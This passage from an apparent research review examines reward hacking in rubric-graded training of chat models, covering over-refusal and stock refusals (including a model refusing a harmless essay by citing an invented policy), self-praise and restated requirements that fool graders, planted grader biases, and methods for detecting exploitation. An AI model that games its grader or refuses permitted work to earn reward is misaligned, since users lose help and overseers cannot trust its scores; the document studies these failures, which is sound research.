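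The grader's reasoning on the essay request shows that the strategy worked because gpt-oss-120b accepted the invented policy as real. It concluded that the essay was disallowed and gave the refusal a 9, although its instructions contained no such policy. Applied correctly, the five rules would have put this answer near the bottom of the scale, since it ignored the user's instruction and was built to win a high score. The high score therefore came from the grader's error rather than the gap in the rules. Liu and colleagues had included the rule against crafted answers because they had seen such answers in preliminary runs. When they rewrote the instructions to target this pattern, gpt-oss-120b still failed to detect it.

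It is less clear why the model learned to refuse. One possibility is that a refusal gives a grader little to criticize, because it contains no essay whose facts or style could be faulted. Developers also train most language models to treat a refusal under a policy as proper conduct, so a grader may tend to approve of one if it accepts the policy as real. There is clearer evidence that training caused the refusals. The starting model was a general-purpose assistant with no evident reason to refuse an essay about good habits, and scores rose sharply only after hundreds of steps of training.

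The strategy also worked on a grader that wasn't used in training. On the public benchmark Arena-Hard-V2, GPT-4.1 compared each model's answers with a baseline model's. The Llama model scored 89.6% on the 250 creative writing prompts, and of the 28 other models compared, only OpenAI's o3 did better. It scored 39.1% on 500 harder prompts, many of them about software and mathematics. The chat models trained from the other two starting points did less well, which Liu and colleagues attribute to differences between the starting models. This kind of training can therefore produce the invented policy, but the experiment doesn't show how often it would.

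In another run, the researchers trained the same Llama model against a reasoning grader that compared pairs of answers. The model scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the harder prompts, using a somewhat different strategy. Besides praising itself, it restated the user's request with extra requirements that its own answer met. GPT-4.1 tended to treat these as the user's real requirements, so it favored the model's answer over the competing one.

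Liu and colleagues also tested whether rubrics would stop chat models from gaming a grader that doesn't reason. They had gpt-oss-120b write a rubric for each instruction, and gave these rubrics to a 14-billion-parameter grader both while training it and while using it to train chat models. The grader's agreement with gpt-oss-120b rose from 87.8 to 89.7, where 100 is perfect agreement, but the chat models still gamed it. An 8-billion-parameter reasoning grader had almost the same agreement, 89.3, but models trained against it scored highly with gpt-oss-120b. Agreement on a fixed set of answers therefore did not reliably predict what would happen in training. The grader still gave a single overall score when it had a rubric, so the experiment leaves open whether separate verdicts would have worked better.

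Self-praise also appeared in training on weighted rubrics, again outside safety. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), a model increasingly claimed that its answers satisfied the rubric even when they lacked the derivation or explanation the user had requested. By step 600, all eight of the model's answers received full credit on 41.2% of prompts. On those prompts, an answer that included the explanation could no longer score higher than one that only claimed to include it.

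Deployed models also cite policies when they refuse, but this alone is not evidence that they have learned to invent policies. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) examined refusals to repeat Wikipedia text on social issues. GPT-5 cited content policy much more often than earlier models, whereas 69.8% of GPT-4.1's refusals were about the length of the text. OpenAI does have content policies, so finding out whether GPT-5 made any up would require comparing each rule it cited with the real ones. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), Li, Wang and colleagues collected 3,200 responses to harmful prompts from 16 models and found that most of the models justified their refusals mainly by appealing to ethics or law rather than policy.

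### Formulaic refusals

Short stock refusals are harder to attribute to gaming, partly because developers have often asked for them, as OpenAI did in its rubrics for GPT-4 and Rule Based Rewards. An older version of the company's Model Spec, quoted in *SpecEval* (2025), limited most refusals to one sentence with a brief apology and a brief statement of inability, and barred models from being preachy. *SpecEval* includes three models' responses to a request for a message from a fake recruiter to a named marketing manager. GPT-4.1's reply, "Sorry, I can't assist with that request", passed. Claude 3.7 and Gemini 2 explained what was wrong with the request and failed for being judgmental.

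Training on cautious human ratings can also produce formulaic refusals. Before Constitutional AI, Bai and colleagues trained models on human comparisons of harm, and these models often gave canned replies such as "I can't answer that" on sensitive subjects. Raters had to choose the more harmless of two answers, and a canned reply seldom loses that comparison. The researchers think the resulting data probably taught their preference models to reward evasiveness.

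For the new comparisons, the researchers told raters to prefer a thoughtful answer to an evasive one if both were equally harmless. Under these instructions, the harmlessness rating of the model trained on human feedback declined in the later stages of training. If the researchers' explanation is right, the reward accurately reflected what raters had originally been asked to choose, and the researchers had since changed what they wanted. The decline still looks like gaming on a graph, because further training against the reward made the measured quality worse.

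Bai and colleagues found that the models they trained on written principles were "virtually never evasive", and that the evasive models were those trained on human comparisons. Shan and Shao's later account contradicts this finding by claiming that over-optimization shifted the meaning of harmlessness in Constitutional AI toward refusing every potentially sensitive query.

Imitation is another ordinary cause. Developers commonly fine-tune a model on example answers before any reinforcement learning, and Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, studied how stock refusals in those examples affect the model. They fine-tuned four base models, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions, on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 harmful requests with safe answers. Most of the safe answers paired a stock refusal, such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request", with a reason. Kim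 and Kim made versions of the data that kept the same requests but removed or reworded one of these two parts.

They then tested the models on harmless questions that resemble harmful ones, taken from the public sets XSTest and OKTest, and on requests that really are harmful. The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B.

| Safety answers in the training data | XSTest questions answered | OKTest questions answered | Harmful requests answered |
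|---|---|---|---|
| Stock refusal and reason | 39% | 41% | 2% |
| Stock refusal only | 48% | 44% | 2% |
| "Thank you for asking!" and reason | 44% | 46% | 4% |
| One of 15 varied refusals and reason | 55% | 55% | 2% |
| Reason only | 71% | 60% | 6% |
| Reason that names the requested act | 80% | 72% | 5% |

The harmful requests in the last column come from MaliciousInstruct. On another set, AdvBench, all six versions answered between 2% and 4% of requests. The stock refusal therefore made the model much less helpful and improved safety by at most a few points. When asked how to blow up a balloon, the model trained on stock refusals with reasons refused, while the one trained on reasons alone gave instructions.

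Varying the wording of the refusals recovered about half the loss on XSTest and about three quarters on OKTest. More surprisingly, putting "Thank you for asking!" in front of every safety answer raised false refusals nearly as much as an apology did, even though the phrase expresses no reluctance. Kim and Kim conclude that much of the problem comes from repeating the same opening. If every answer to a frightening-looking question starts the same way, the model can learn to connect that opening with words like "shoot" or "kill" and give less weight to what the user wants.

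To test this, they added the refusal sentence only to training answers whose question contained a chosen word. When the word was "shoot", the share of harmless "shoot" questions the model answered fell from 88% to 72%, while results for "drug", "kill" and "steal" hardly changed. But the share of harmless questions about money it answered fell from 60% to 42% or lower in every version, including those in which the refusal sentence had nothing to do with money, so the chosen word doesn't explain every drop.

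These models learned a stock sentence from examples and applied it too widely. They could not have been gaming a reward, because they received none. Kim and Kim got a similar pattern without any training, by placing a handful of example conversations in the prompt. Llama-3.1-8B answered 52% of the harmless XSTest questions when the examples contained both stock refusals and reasons, and 81% when they contained only reasons.

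Many models trained on safety rubrics, including Mu and colleagues' model, first went through the same kind of fine-tuning. If such a model gives the same apology to every harmful request, it may have learned the apology before the reward was applied. Researchers could find out by comparing the model's answers from before and after reinforcement learning, and checking whether the apology spread to requests where the written policy did not call for it.

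### Hedging that commits to nothing

Hedging is a common complaint about chat models. There is little direct evidence that training on written safety rules causes it, but it could. Suppose a rubric for questions about medicines gives credit for noting that risks differ between people. An answer like "This may be safe for some people and unsafe for others, depending on individual circumstances" would get the credit without telling the user anything useful. It would also avoid any penalty for false claims, since it makes hardly any claims. A model that isn't sure of the right dose could score higher on average by writing this than by guessing.

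The closest measurement is evidence against this, though it covers only refusals. Li and colleagues checked 77 refusals by hand from the models in their study of refusal wording and found no hedges. But they counted only phrases that soften a refusal, such as "I'm not sure I can help with that", so they would have missed a vague answer to a question that the model did agree to answer. To measure that kind of hedging, researchers would need to ask questions with known answers at several points during training and count how often the model commits to an answer. A falling count could mean more hedging, but it could also mean that the model had become more honest about what it doesn't know.

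### Disclaimers in deployed models

In the best-known measurement of disclaimers, *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) asked models released between 2022 and 2025 500 medical questions, three times each. The share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 26.3% for models released in 2022 to 12.4% for 2023, 7.5% for 2024 and 0.97% for 2025. If rule-based rewards generally pushed models toward disclaimers, one might expect that share to have risen as these rewards spread.

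The 2022 figure comes from one model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, which included a disclaimer in 80.7% of its answers about mental health but only 0.3% of those about drug safety and interactions. The 2024 average also combines very different rates, such as 57.2% for Gemini 1.5 Flash and 2.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For medical images, Sharma and colleagues report a similar decline, from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025, but the 2025 figure is hard to reconcile with their results for individual models. Gemini 2.0 Flash included disclaimers with between 26% and 69% of images, depending on the type of image, and a simple average over the four 2025 models is about 10%.

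The definition of a disclaimer matters even more. Sharma and colleagues counted only explicit statements that the model is not a medical professional or is not qualified to give medical advice. They deliberately excluded "I suggest you consult your physician", the kind of sentence a rubric might reward. In *Assessing ChatGPT as a Medical Consultation Assistant for Chronic Hepatitis B*, ChatGPT-3.5 recommended seeing a doctor or other health care provider in 61.4% of its answers, but wrote that it was not a doctor, or could not diagnose or treat, in only 10.8% of its answers to clinical questions.

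In *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*, Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues (2026) included referrals and got very different results for recent models. In July 2025 they sent 227 real patient questions to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 3 and DeepSeek V3. Of the 908 answers, 97% advised seeing a medical professional, either outright or if symptoms continued or got worse. The decline that Sharma and colleagues measured may therefore mostly reflect the loss of one kind of sentence, while advice to see a doctor remained nearly universal.

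Explicit disclaimers still appear in some settings. *Potential and Pitfalls of Multimodal Large Language Models in Cerebral Palsy* found them in 96.9% of GPT-4o's answers about hip X-rays, though Sharma and colleagues had found none in the November 2024 version's answers about mammograms. *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models*, a study of low back pain that covered newer models, found a health disclaimer in 82.8% of answers to text questions and 28% of answers to questions with images. ChatGPT 5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet included one in every answer to a text question.

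Part of this variation probably comes from how researchers phrase their questions. *Assessing large language models as assistive tools in medical consultations* compared several prompt styles for questions about Kawasaki disease, a childhood illness. GPT-4o included a disclaimer or a reminder to see a professional in 1.3% of its answers under one style and around 70% under another. Because the model was the same in both cases, a difference this large between two studies need not reflect a difference in training.

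Sharma and colleagues say they cannot identify which design changes caused the decline in disclaimers, because the companies do not publish the details. Developers may have deliberately removed disclaimers after users complained, rewarded shorter answers, or stopped asking for disclaimers in their written policies. The decline therefore does not prove that gaming has decreased.

It is more informative to test whether the stock sentence appears where it is needed. Reis and colleagues had a doctor and a psychologist rate the urgency of each patient's question, and all four models gave stronger referrals for more urgent cases. Only two of GPT-4o's 23 urgent referrals went to patients whose cases the raters considered low in urgency. To that extent, the models were responding to the patient's situation. But the raters also judged that online advice would be enough to begin with for 77 of the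 227 questions, and GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 3 still told most of these patients outright to see a professional. The models may have learned to give referrals because they earn credit, or their developers may have decided that an unnecessary appointment is better than a missed illness.

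## How do models exploit a grader's mistakes?

Liu and colleagues read about 100 answers and discovered that gpt-oss-120b was accepting invented policies. Reading answers can reveal a mistake, but it doesn't show how much of a rising reward comes from mistakes or whether they become more common during training. Mahmoud and colleagues measured both by having stronger models check the grader's verdicts at regular intervals. They used medical and science rubrics, for which the grader gives a separate verdict on each criterion.

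The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open chat model, in four runs, one for each combination of subject (medicine or science) and grader (weak or strong). The weak grader was GPT-4o-mini, the strong one was gpt-oss-120b, and all other training settings were identical. A panel of three models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then graded the trained models' answers using the same rubrics and instructions. The panel's scores were never used as rewards, so the trained models couldn't learn its weaknesses. If the training grader's score rises and the panel's doesn't, the rubric alone can't explain the difference, because both scores use it.

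### The exploitation rate

An untrained model already meets some criteria, so Mahmoud and colleagues looked only at credit that the model had gained during training. Every 25 training steps, they graded its answers to the same 300 test prompts. A criterion is newly credited if the training grader marks it as met now but did not do so 25 steps earlier. The exploitation rate is the share of these new credits that all three panel members reject, with each criterion counted according to its weight:

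$$E_t = \frac{\sum_{c \in C_t} w_c\, r_c}{\sum_{c \in C_t} w_c}$$

Here $C_t$ is the set of criteria, across all test prompts, that are newly credited at step $t$. The weight of criterion $c$ is $w_c$, and $r_c$ is 1 if the whole panel rejects it and 0 otherwise. If ten criteria of equal weight gain credit between two checks and the panel unanimously rejects four of them, the rate is 40%.

The table gives the rate for each run. It also shows how often each grader disagreed with the panel's majority on answers from the untrained model, as a share of all its verdicts.

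| Subject | Training grader | Too generous | Too strict | Exploitation rate during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | GPT-4o-mini | 10.3% | 6.8% | 39%, rising to 65% |
| Science | GPT-4o-mini | 19.8% | 4.4% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| Medicine | gpt-oss-120b | 4.8% | 3.2% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science | gpt-oss-120b | 5.5% | 2.4% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The panel would not have given most of the credit that the models gained from the weak grader late in training. The training reward kept rising, while the panel's score leveled off. In medicine, the panel's score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then fell to 0.36 by step 450.

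The exploitation rate starts far above the grader's ordinary error rate, probably because it counts only verdicts that changed to "met". A verdict can change this way because the answer improved or because the grader made a mistake, so mistakes make up a larger share of changed verdicts than of all verdicts. The rate can also rise if wrong credits become more frequent or real improvements run out. Either would count as gaming here, because the reward kept rising after the panel's score had stopped.

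Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the medical run with the weak grader on larger models of 14 and 32 billion parameters. These models earned higher scores from the panel, but their exploitation rates also started near 39% and climbed by about 25 points.

The researchers also tested the medical models on HealthBench, with GPT-4.1 as the grader. The model trained with the weak grader improved from 21.4% to 29.3% by step 200, then slipped to 27.7% by step 450. The model trained with the strong grader reached 31.9% at step 350 and was still at 31.6% at step 450. By this measure, exploiting the weak grader reduced the model's improvement but did not leave it worse than before training. But HealthBench itself uses a rubric, and comparisons made without one were less favorable.

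The reliability of these figures depends on the panel. Mahmoud and colleagues compared it with medical and science experts on about 3,200 verdicts in each subject, using macro-F1, a measure of agreement that gives equal weight to met and unmet criteria. The panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3. The strong training grader did as well as the panel, scoring just over 80 in both subjects, while the weak one scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science. Requiring the panel to be unanimous barely changed its agreement with the experts.

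This makes the strong grader's exploitation rate hard to interpret. When gpt-oss-120b credits a criterion and the panel rejects it, the comparison with experts gives little reason to think that the panel is usually right. Some of the 15–28% may be disagreement between graders of similar quality. The upward trend with the weak grader is harder to dismiss, because an overly strict panel would have affected all four runs. But each run was done only once, and the experts graded answers from GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, not from models trained against a grader.

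### What the graders got wrong

Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 cases in which the training grader marked a criterion as met and the whole panel rejected it. For each case, GPT-5.4 read both sides' explanations and wrote one sentence on why the grader failed. The researchers grouped these sentences into three kinds of mistake. Their cases come from medicine and science, so the safety rules below are made up to illustrate each kind in a safety rubric.

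In 36.0% of cases, the criterion had several parts and the grader gave credit to an answer that met only some of them. Suppose a rule requires an answer to warn against mixing two cleaning products and to explain what to do if someone has breathed the fumes. An answer that gives only the warning gets full credit. In most of these cases, the answer left out a required part, as in this example, and in only a few did it give a list with too few items. The grading instructions allowed credit only if an answer met every part.

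In another 34.6%, the grader gave credit for something the answer didn't state. Suppose a user asks for a former partner's new address, and the rule requires the model to say that it will not help find the person. The answer reads, "It might be healthier to focus on your own future." A grader may infer a refusal from this and give credit, although the user could reasonably ask again. About half of these answers omitted the main claim, and the rest made the claim but left out a required reason or qualification.

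The remaining 29.4% were imprecise matches. In most of them, the grader seemed to have checked only whether the answer was on the right topic. For example, if a child has swallowed someone else's tablets, a rule might require the answer to recommend calling a poison control center at once. The grader accepts an answer that suggests an appointment with a pediatrician instead, because it is on the same subject and sounds responsible. This kind of mistake seems especially likely to encourage boilerplate, since one general sentence about seeking medical help is roughly on topic for many safety criteria.

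The weak grader produced about seven times as many wrong credits as the strong one, but the proportions of the three kinds were nearly the same for both graders, in both subjects and throughout training. However, the categories reflect the panel's point of view, because GPT-5.4 was a panel member and was instructed to explain how the grader had been fooled.

Stronger graders also make mistakes on difficult cases. *Checking the Checkers* reports a test of 18 graders on the harder half of a set of disputed criteria from instruction-following rubrics. Their balanced accuracy ranged from about 56% to 85%, where guessing would give 50%.

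### A warning signal from the trained model

Computing the exploitation rate requires three expensive models to grade every criterion at every check. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore devised a second measure, the self-internalization gap, which needs no grader. The idea is that a model that has learned what the rubric requires should answer in much the same way whether or not it can see the rubric.

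At each check, the researchers put the rubric in the trained model's instructions and had it write 10 answers to each of 300 test prompts. They then removed the rubric and calculated how likely the same model would have been to write those same answers without it. The gap is the average difference:

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{nK}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{K}\left[\ell^{\text{prompt}}(o_{i,j}) - \ell^{\text{cond}}(o_{i,j})\right]$$

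Here $n$ is the number of prompts, $K$ is the number of answers to each, and $o_{i,j}$ is one answer. $\ell^{\text{cond}}$ is the average log-probability of the answer's tokens with the rubric present, and $\ell^{\text{prompt}}$ is the average without it. The gap is normally negative because the model wrote the answers with the rubric present. For example, a gap of −0.2 would mean that removing the rubric makes each token about 0.82 times as likely, on a geometric average. A gap closer to zero means that the model's ordinary answers are more like the ones it writes with the rubric present.

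In each of the four runs, the gap correlated strongly with the panel's score (0.91 to 0.97). With the strong grader, the gap kept closing until the end of training. With the weak grader, it closed until partway through, then leveled off or widened. In every run, the gap came closest to zero within 100 steps of the panel's highest score. The training reward peaked at or near the end of every run, so it didn't show when the panel's score had peaked.

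The gap works as a signal because answers written with the rubric in view are good by the panel's standard. In medicine, the untrained model scored 0.75 when it could see the rubric and 0.25 when it couldn't. No training run brought its scores without the rubric up to 0.75. A model that learns to satisfy a weak grader presumably moves toward a different kind of answer, so it stops getting closer to the answers it would write with the rubric in view. Length doesn't explain the result, because answers grew most in the runs with the weak grader, where the gap stopped closing.

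Stopping training when the gap was smallest would have brought only a small practical benefit in these experiments. Across three model sizes trained with the weak medical grader, it would have lost at most 0.13% of the best panel score, compared with 0.45% to 1.81% for stopping at the peak of the training reward. The signal also takes the rubric as its target, so developers can't use it to detect problems the rubric leaves out.

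### Which mistakes a model finds first

Some grader errors do little harm. In one experiment described in *Checking the Checkers*, a model trained with the rewards reversed for 40% of math questions still scored 72% on a standard test, compared with 76% when all the rewards were correct. In another, on arithmetic, the checker credited wrong answers if they contained a particular word, and accuracy fell from 86% to under 1%. The harm depends mostly on whether the model being trained can trigger the mistake, as it could in the second experiment by writing that word.

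A real grader has many flaws at once, which makes it difficult to tell why a model exploits one before another. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, dealt with this by planting a single known flaw. Their test environment, CHERRL, uses two graders. One scores an answer against the rubric as usual, and the other looks only for a chosen feature, such as a stock phrase. The training reward is

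$$J_{\text{biased}} = J_{\text{clean}} + \alpha\, b$$

where $J_{\text{clean}}$ is the ordinary rubric score, $b$ is 1 if the answer has the feature and 0 if it doesn't, and $\alpha$ is the size of the bonus, normally 0.5. The researchers recorded the two parts separately, so they could see when the reward started to come from the bonus. They dated the start of exploitation to the step at which the bonus had added a noticeable amount to the average reward and the feature had become common among high-scoring answers.

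Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on two sets of rubrics, one medical (HealthBench) and one for following instructions (VerInstruct). They planted four biases in each set, one per run, favoring particular words, a warm tone, self-praise or a fixed layout. The model exploited the bias in six of the eight runs.

| Rubrics | Favored feature | Odds ratio early in training | Exploitation began |
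|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | Warm or reassuring closing | 1.02 | Step 68 |
| Medical | Closing phrase such as "feel free" | 0.91 | Step 91 |
| Instruction following | "Empower" and related words | 1.09 | Step 116 |
| Instruction following | Three-part layout | 0.86 | Step 301 |
| Medical | Self-praise | 0.57 | Step 460 |
| Instruction following | Self-praise | 0.53 | Step 478 |

The model never exploited the warm tone in the instruction-following run or the fixed layout in the medical run. Wang and colleagues suspect that these features were too rare in answers to such prompts, and that they might have emerged with longer training.

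The odds ratio in the table measures whether a feature tended to accompany good answers during the first 60 steps, before any exploitation began. It is the odds of the feature appearing in answers that did well on the clean score, divided by the odds of it appearing in answers that did badly. A ratio of 1 means the feature was equally common in both. Self-praise had a ratio of a little over 0.5, so the odds of it appearing were almost twice as high in bad answers.

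The score applies to whole answers, so if good medical answers often end warmly, warm endings become more common even without a bonus. The model then has more chances to earn the bonus. If self-praise appears mostly in poor answers, the clean score discourages it while the bonus encourages it, so exploitation starts later. The pattern held when the researchers changed the size of the bonus, but it rests on six runs of one small model, and no ratio is far above 1. The runs therefore show that a feature of bad answers takes longer to exploit, but they provide less evidence about features strongly tied to good answers.

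*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) suggests that the mistake a model exploits first depends on both how often the model already writes a given type of reply and how often the grader wrongly accepts it. The researchers trained a small model on math problems, with a language model as the grader, and studied replies that contain no mathematics but that graders sometimes mark as correct. For each type of empty reply, they multiplied how often the model wrote it before reinforcement learning by how often the grader accepted it. In all 12 of the main runs in which exploitation occurred, the model first exploited the type with the highest product. The type that the grader accepted most often came first in only six of those runs.

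Lyu and colleagues had to add these replies to the fine-tuning data because the model rarely wrote them otherwise. Even then, the model exploited the grader only on hard problems. Like Mahmoud and colleagues, they trained with GRPO. On a problem that the model usually gets wrong, a trick that the grader accepts may be the only answer in its group to earn credit, so training reinforces it strongly. On an easy problem, training reinforces the trick much less because most honest answers earn credit too.

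The same reasoning suggests that the flaws that matter most in safety training are those that reward what models already do often. Chat models already apologize, add disclaimers and recommend professionals very often, so a model should quickly start exploiting a grader that is too generous to any of these. A more serious flaw may go unused because the model almost never writes the answer that would trigger it. Neither experiment tested this on safety rubrics.

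Once exploitation began in CHERRL, it usually spread fast. In five of the six runs, the favored feature became at least 40% more common over the next 100 steps. The exception was the three-part layout, which was hard for the small model, Qwen3-4B, to produce. When told to use this layout, the model succeeded only 66% of the time, compared with at least 95% for the other features.

The biases that took the model longest to exploit hurt its performance most. On HealthBench, the model scored 42.8% before training and 47.4% after training on the clean reward. It scored 43.2% when the reward included a bonus for warm closings and 44.4% with a bonus for the stock phrase, losing much of the benefit of training. With a bonus for self-praise it scored 36.1%, well below its score before training. However, a bonus of 0.5 is large, and the second grader checked only for the favored feature, so a real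 grader's bias might do less harm.

### Finding exploitation in training logs

Developers outside such an experiment don't have a clean score to compare with the reward. Wang and colleagues therefore built an agent that looks for exploitation in ordinary training logs. The agent is a language model with tools for reading files and running calculations. It receives each prompt, answer, rubric and total score, but not the clean score or the bonus. In successful runs, it compared early and late answers, identified a possible shortcut, measured how common the shortcut was at several training steps, and narrowed down when it began to spread.

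The better of its two versions detected exploitation in all six exploited runs. Its estimates of the starting step were off by 20 steps on average, and most of that error came from the three-part layout, which spread so gradually that its true starting point was unclear. This version cost about five cents a run. General-purpose coding agents also detected all six cases but estimated the starting steps less accurately. Two simpler monitors, which examined samples from individual steps without comparing them over time, missed three of the six.

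The test's main weakness is that every run contained exploitation. An agent that always raised an alarm would have scored six out of six, so the results don't show how often the agent raises false alarms. CHERRL had already produced two runs in which the model ignored the planted bias, and these would have been natural controls. The agent was also better at detecting when a shortcut began than at identifying what it was. In the medical run with warm closings, it placed the start at step 75, close to the true step 68. But it described the problem as padding with "meta-commentary", which might have led a developer to correct the wrong thing.

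### Mistakes about safety and refusals

None of these training experiments used a safety rubric, but researchers have tested how graders judge safety. In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) asked 11 language models to judge which of two sources of answers was safer. Apologetic wording alone could shift a grader's preferences by up to 98%. Larger graders were not consistently more resistant, and combining several graders' verdicts reduced the effect without removing it. This bias occurred naturally but resembles CHERRL's planted bias for a warm tone. Because chat models apologize so readily, it would probably be among the first flaws a model exploited, though Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant did not train a model to test this.

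Deciding whether a response is a refusal sounds easier than deciding whether it is safe, and some graders do it well. Li and colleagues found that their grader matched human labels on 95 of 100 responses. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026), a person checked a sample chosen to include many difficult cases and confirmed 59 of the 66 responses that two graders had both marked as refusals. In nearly all the disagreements, the graders had marked a refusal where the person saw an answer.

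A grader's accuracy can also vary between languages. In *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026), native speakers reviewed a grader's refusal labels in several Indian languages. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement was between 0.85 and 0.91 in most of the languages but only 0.56 in Telugu, where four prompts accounted for 46 of the 68 disagreements. In training, errors concentrated like this would probably matter more than the same number scattered at random.

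People don't always agree on what a refusal is. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared a widely used refusal classifier, WildGuard, with three human annotators. The annotators agreed with one another on 90% to 95% of responses, and WildGuard agreed with them about as often. The disputed responses typically asked for clarification, corrected the question's premise, or mentioned a limitation before giving partial help.

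Grader errors were much more common in a study by Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2026), *How Safety Training Suppresses Cultural Knowledge in LLMs*. The researchers asked 26 models survey questions about social and political values in the Middle East and North Africa, which models sometimes decline to answer, and used a small grader with 4 billion parameters to identify refusals. Three annotators reviewed 500 answers that the grader had labeled as refusals. By majority vote, they found that 136 of them (27%) contained a substantive answer. The annotators agreed almost perfectly, so most of these cases were not borderline. An automatic screen that had closely matched their judgments flagged 36.5% of the study's 218,901 refusal labels as likely errors.

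Zahraei and colleagues found three patterns among the mislabeled answers. Some models said they had no data on the question but then gave an estimate. Some were asked to answer as a resident of a particular country but answered as an AI system. Others refused, for example by saying they could not offer personal opinions, and then gave the requested number as a hypothetical. The labeling errors were concentrated in models that write long, hedged answers. Correcting the labels reduced the average extra refusal rate on sensitive questions only slightly, from 7.3 to 6.2 percentage points, but for one such model, FANAR-1.9B, it fell from 20.5 to 1.9.

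These questions were harmless, and no model was training against the grader. In a safety rubric, the effect of the same mistake would depend on the response the policy requires. If the policy requires an answer, a hedged but useful one would lose credit, and training would discourage hedging even where the uncertainty was real. If the policy requires a refusal, a model could earn credit by declining in its first sentence and then supplying the dangerous information as a hypothetical. Mu and colleagues' separate criterion for disallowed content should catch such an answer, unless the opening refusal also leads the grader to misjudge that criterion.

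## Why can a correctly graded rubric still reward worse answers?

Even a grader that made no mistakes would enforce only the criteria in the rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues compared answers from the medical model they had trained with the strong grader to the untrained model's answers on 500 prompts. The same panel of three frontier models judged the answers with and without the rubric. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it had the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it did not.

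A lenient training grader can't explain this reversal, because the panel also found that the trained model met more of the criteria. But when judging without the rubric, the panel didn't rate the model's answers as better. For those judgments, the panel members scored each answer from 1 to 7 on five qualities and then gave an overall score.

| Quality | Untrained model | Trained model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
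| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

The judges' instructions somewhat favor this result, because they call for counting false claims and scoring a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. That is a sensible standard for medical advice, but a judge told to value thoroughness might have scored the trained model higher. All three judges' results pointed in the same direction, though the judges are language models and could share a bias.

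A stronger grader reduced the decline in quality but did not eliminate it. In medicine, overall quality fell by 2.26 points when the model trained with the weak grader and by roughly one point with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 points with the weak grader and 0.31 with the strong one.

### What the criteria paid for

Mahmoud and colleagues think the cause is what the rubrics reward. A presence criterion rewards an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a certain format. An absence criterion rewards it for avoiding something, or for being correct throughout. The researchers had a language model sort the 12,956 criteria for these prompts and found that presence criteria carried 90.2% of the weight and absence criteria 8.6%. Nearly half of the total weight was for making specific assertions, such as that plasma volume rises more than red cell mass in pregnancy.

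During training, the share of presence criteria the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest rise was in disclaimer criteria, a type of presence criterion, from 25.6% to 60.4%. These criteria carried only 8.4% of the weight but accounted for more than a fifth of the total gain. The safety rating didn't rise, even though the judges were told to count appropriate caveats in an answer's favor.

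The answers also grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters and contained more false claims. To see whether these changes were related, the researchers compared each prompt's results at different points in training with that prompt's own average. Pooling all the prompts would hide the pattern, because hard questions get both low rubric scores and many errors. When the model met more presence criteria on a prompt, its answer tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.53) and to contain more false claims (0.20). Absence criteria showed no link with length.

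The *proportion* of false claims, however, had almost no correlation with presence criteria (−0.01). The trained model seems to have made more mistakes mainly because it made more claims, though a patient reading the answer would still see more false statements. The judges' scale for factual correctness is based on the number of errors, not adjusted for length, so part of the 0.85-point fall may count the effect of length a second time.

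HealthBench is more balanced, with 76.1% of the weight on presence criteria and 22.5% on absence criteria. On its prompts, the same trained model lost only 0.24 points overall and 0.42 on correctness. Mahmoud and colleagues consider this consistent with the better balance, but the balance can't explain the smaller losses, because the model never trained on HealthBench's rubrics and the judges who gave these ratings didn't see them. A more likely reason is that the model's answers to these prompts grew only 1.7 times longer.

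HealthBench can also overrate long answers. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) therefore also reports scores adjusted for length. On the harder part of the benchmark, the medical model KMed-31B wrote about 4,100 characters per answer, compared with 1,700 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The adjustment changed KMed-31B's ranking, leaving it behind both GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.

### An example with five criteria

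Suppose someone asks whether they need antibiotics for a cold, and the rubric has four positive criteria and one negative. The short answer says that antibiotics don't work against the viruses that cause colds, and suggests rest and fluids. The padded answer says the same, adds a list of warning signs and advice to see a doctor, and claims that vitamin C will clear a cold within a day.

| Criterion | Weight | Short answer | Padded answer |
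|---|---|---|---|
| Explains that antibiotics don't work on colds | 3 | Yes | Yes |
| Suggests a way to ease the symptoms | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| Lists signs of something more serious | 2 | No | Yes |
| Advises seeing a professional | 1 | No | Yes |
| Makes an unsupported claim | −1 | No | Yes |

Mahmoud and colleagues' reward gives credit for meeting positive criteria and for avoiding negative ones:

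$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\,g_k + \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

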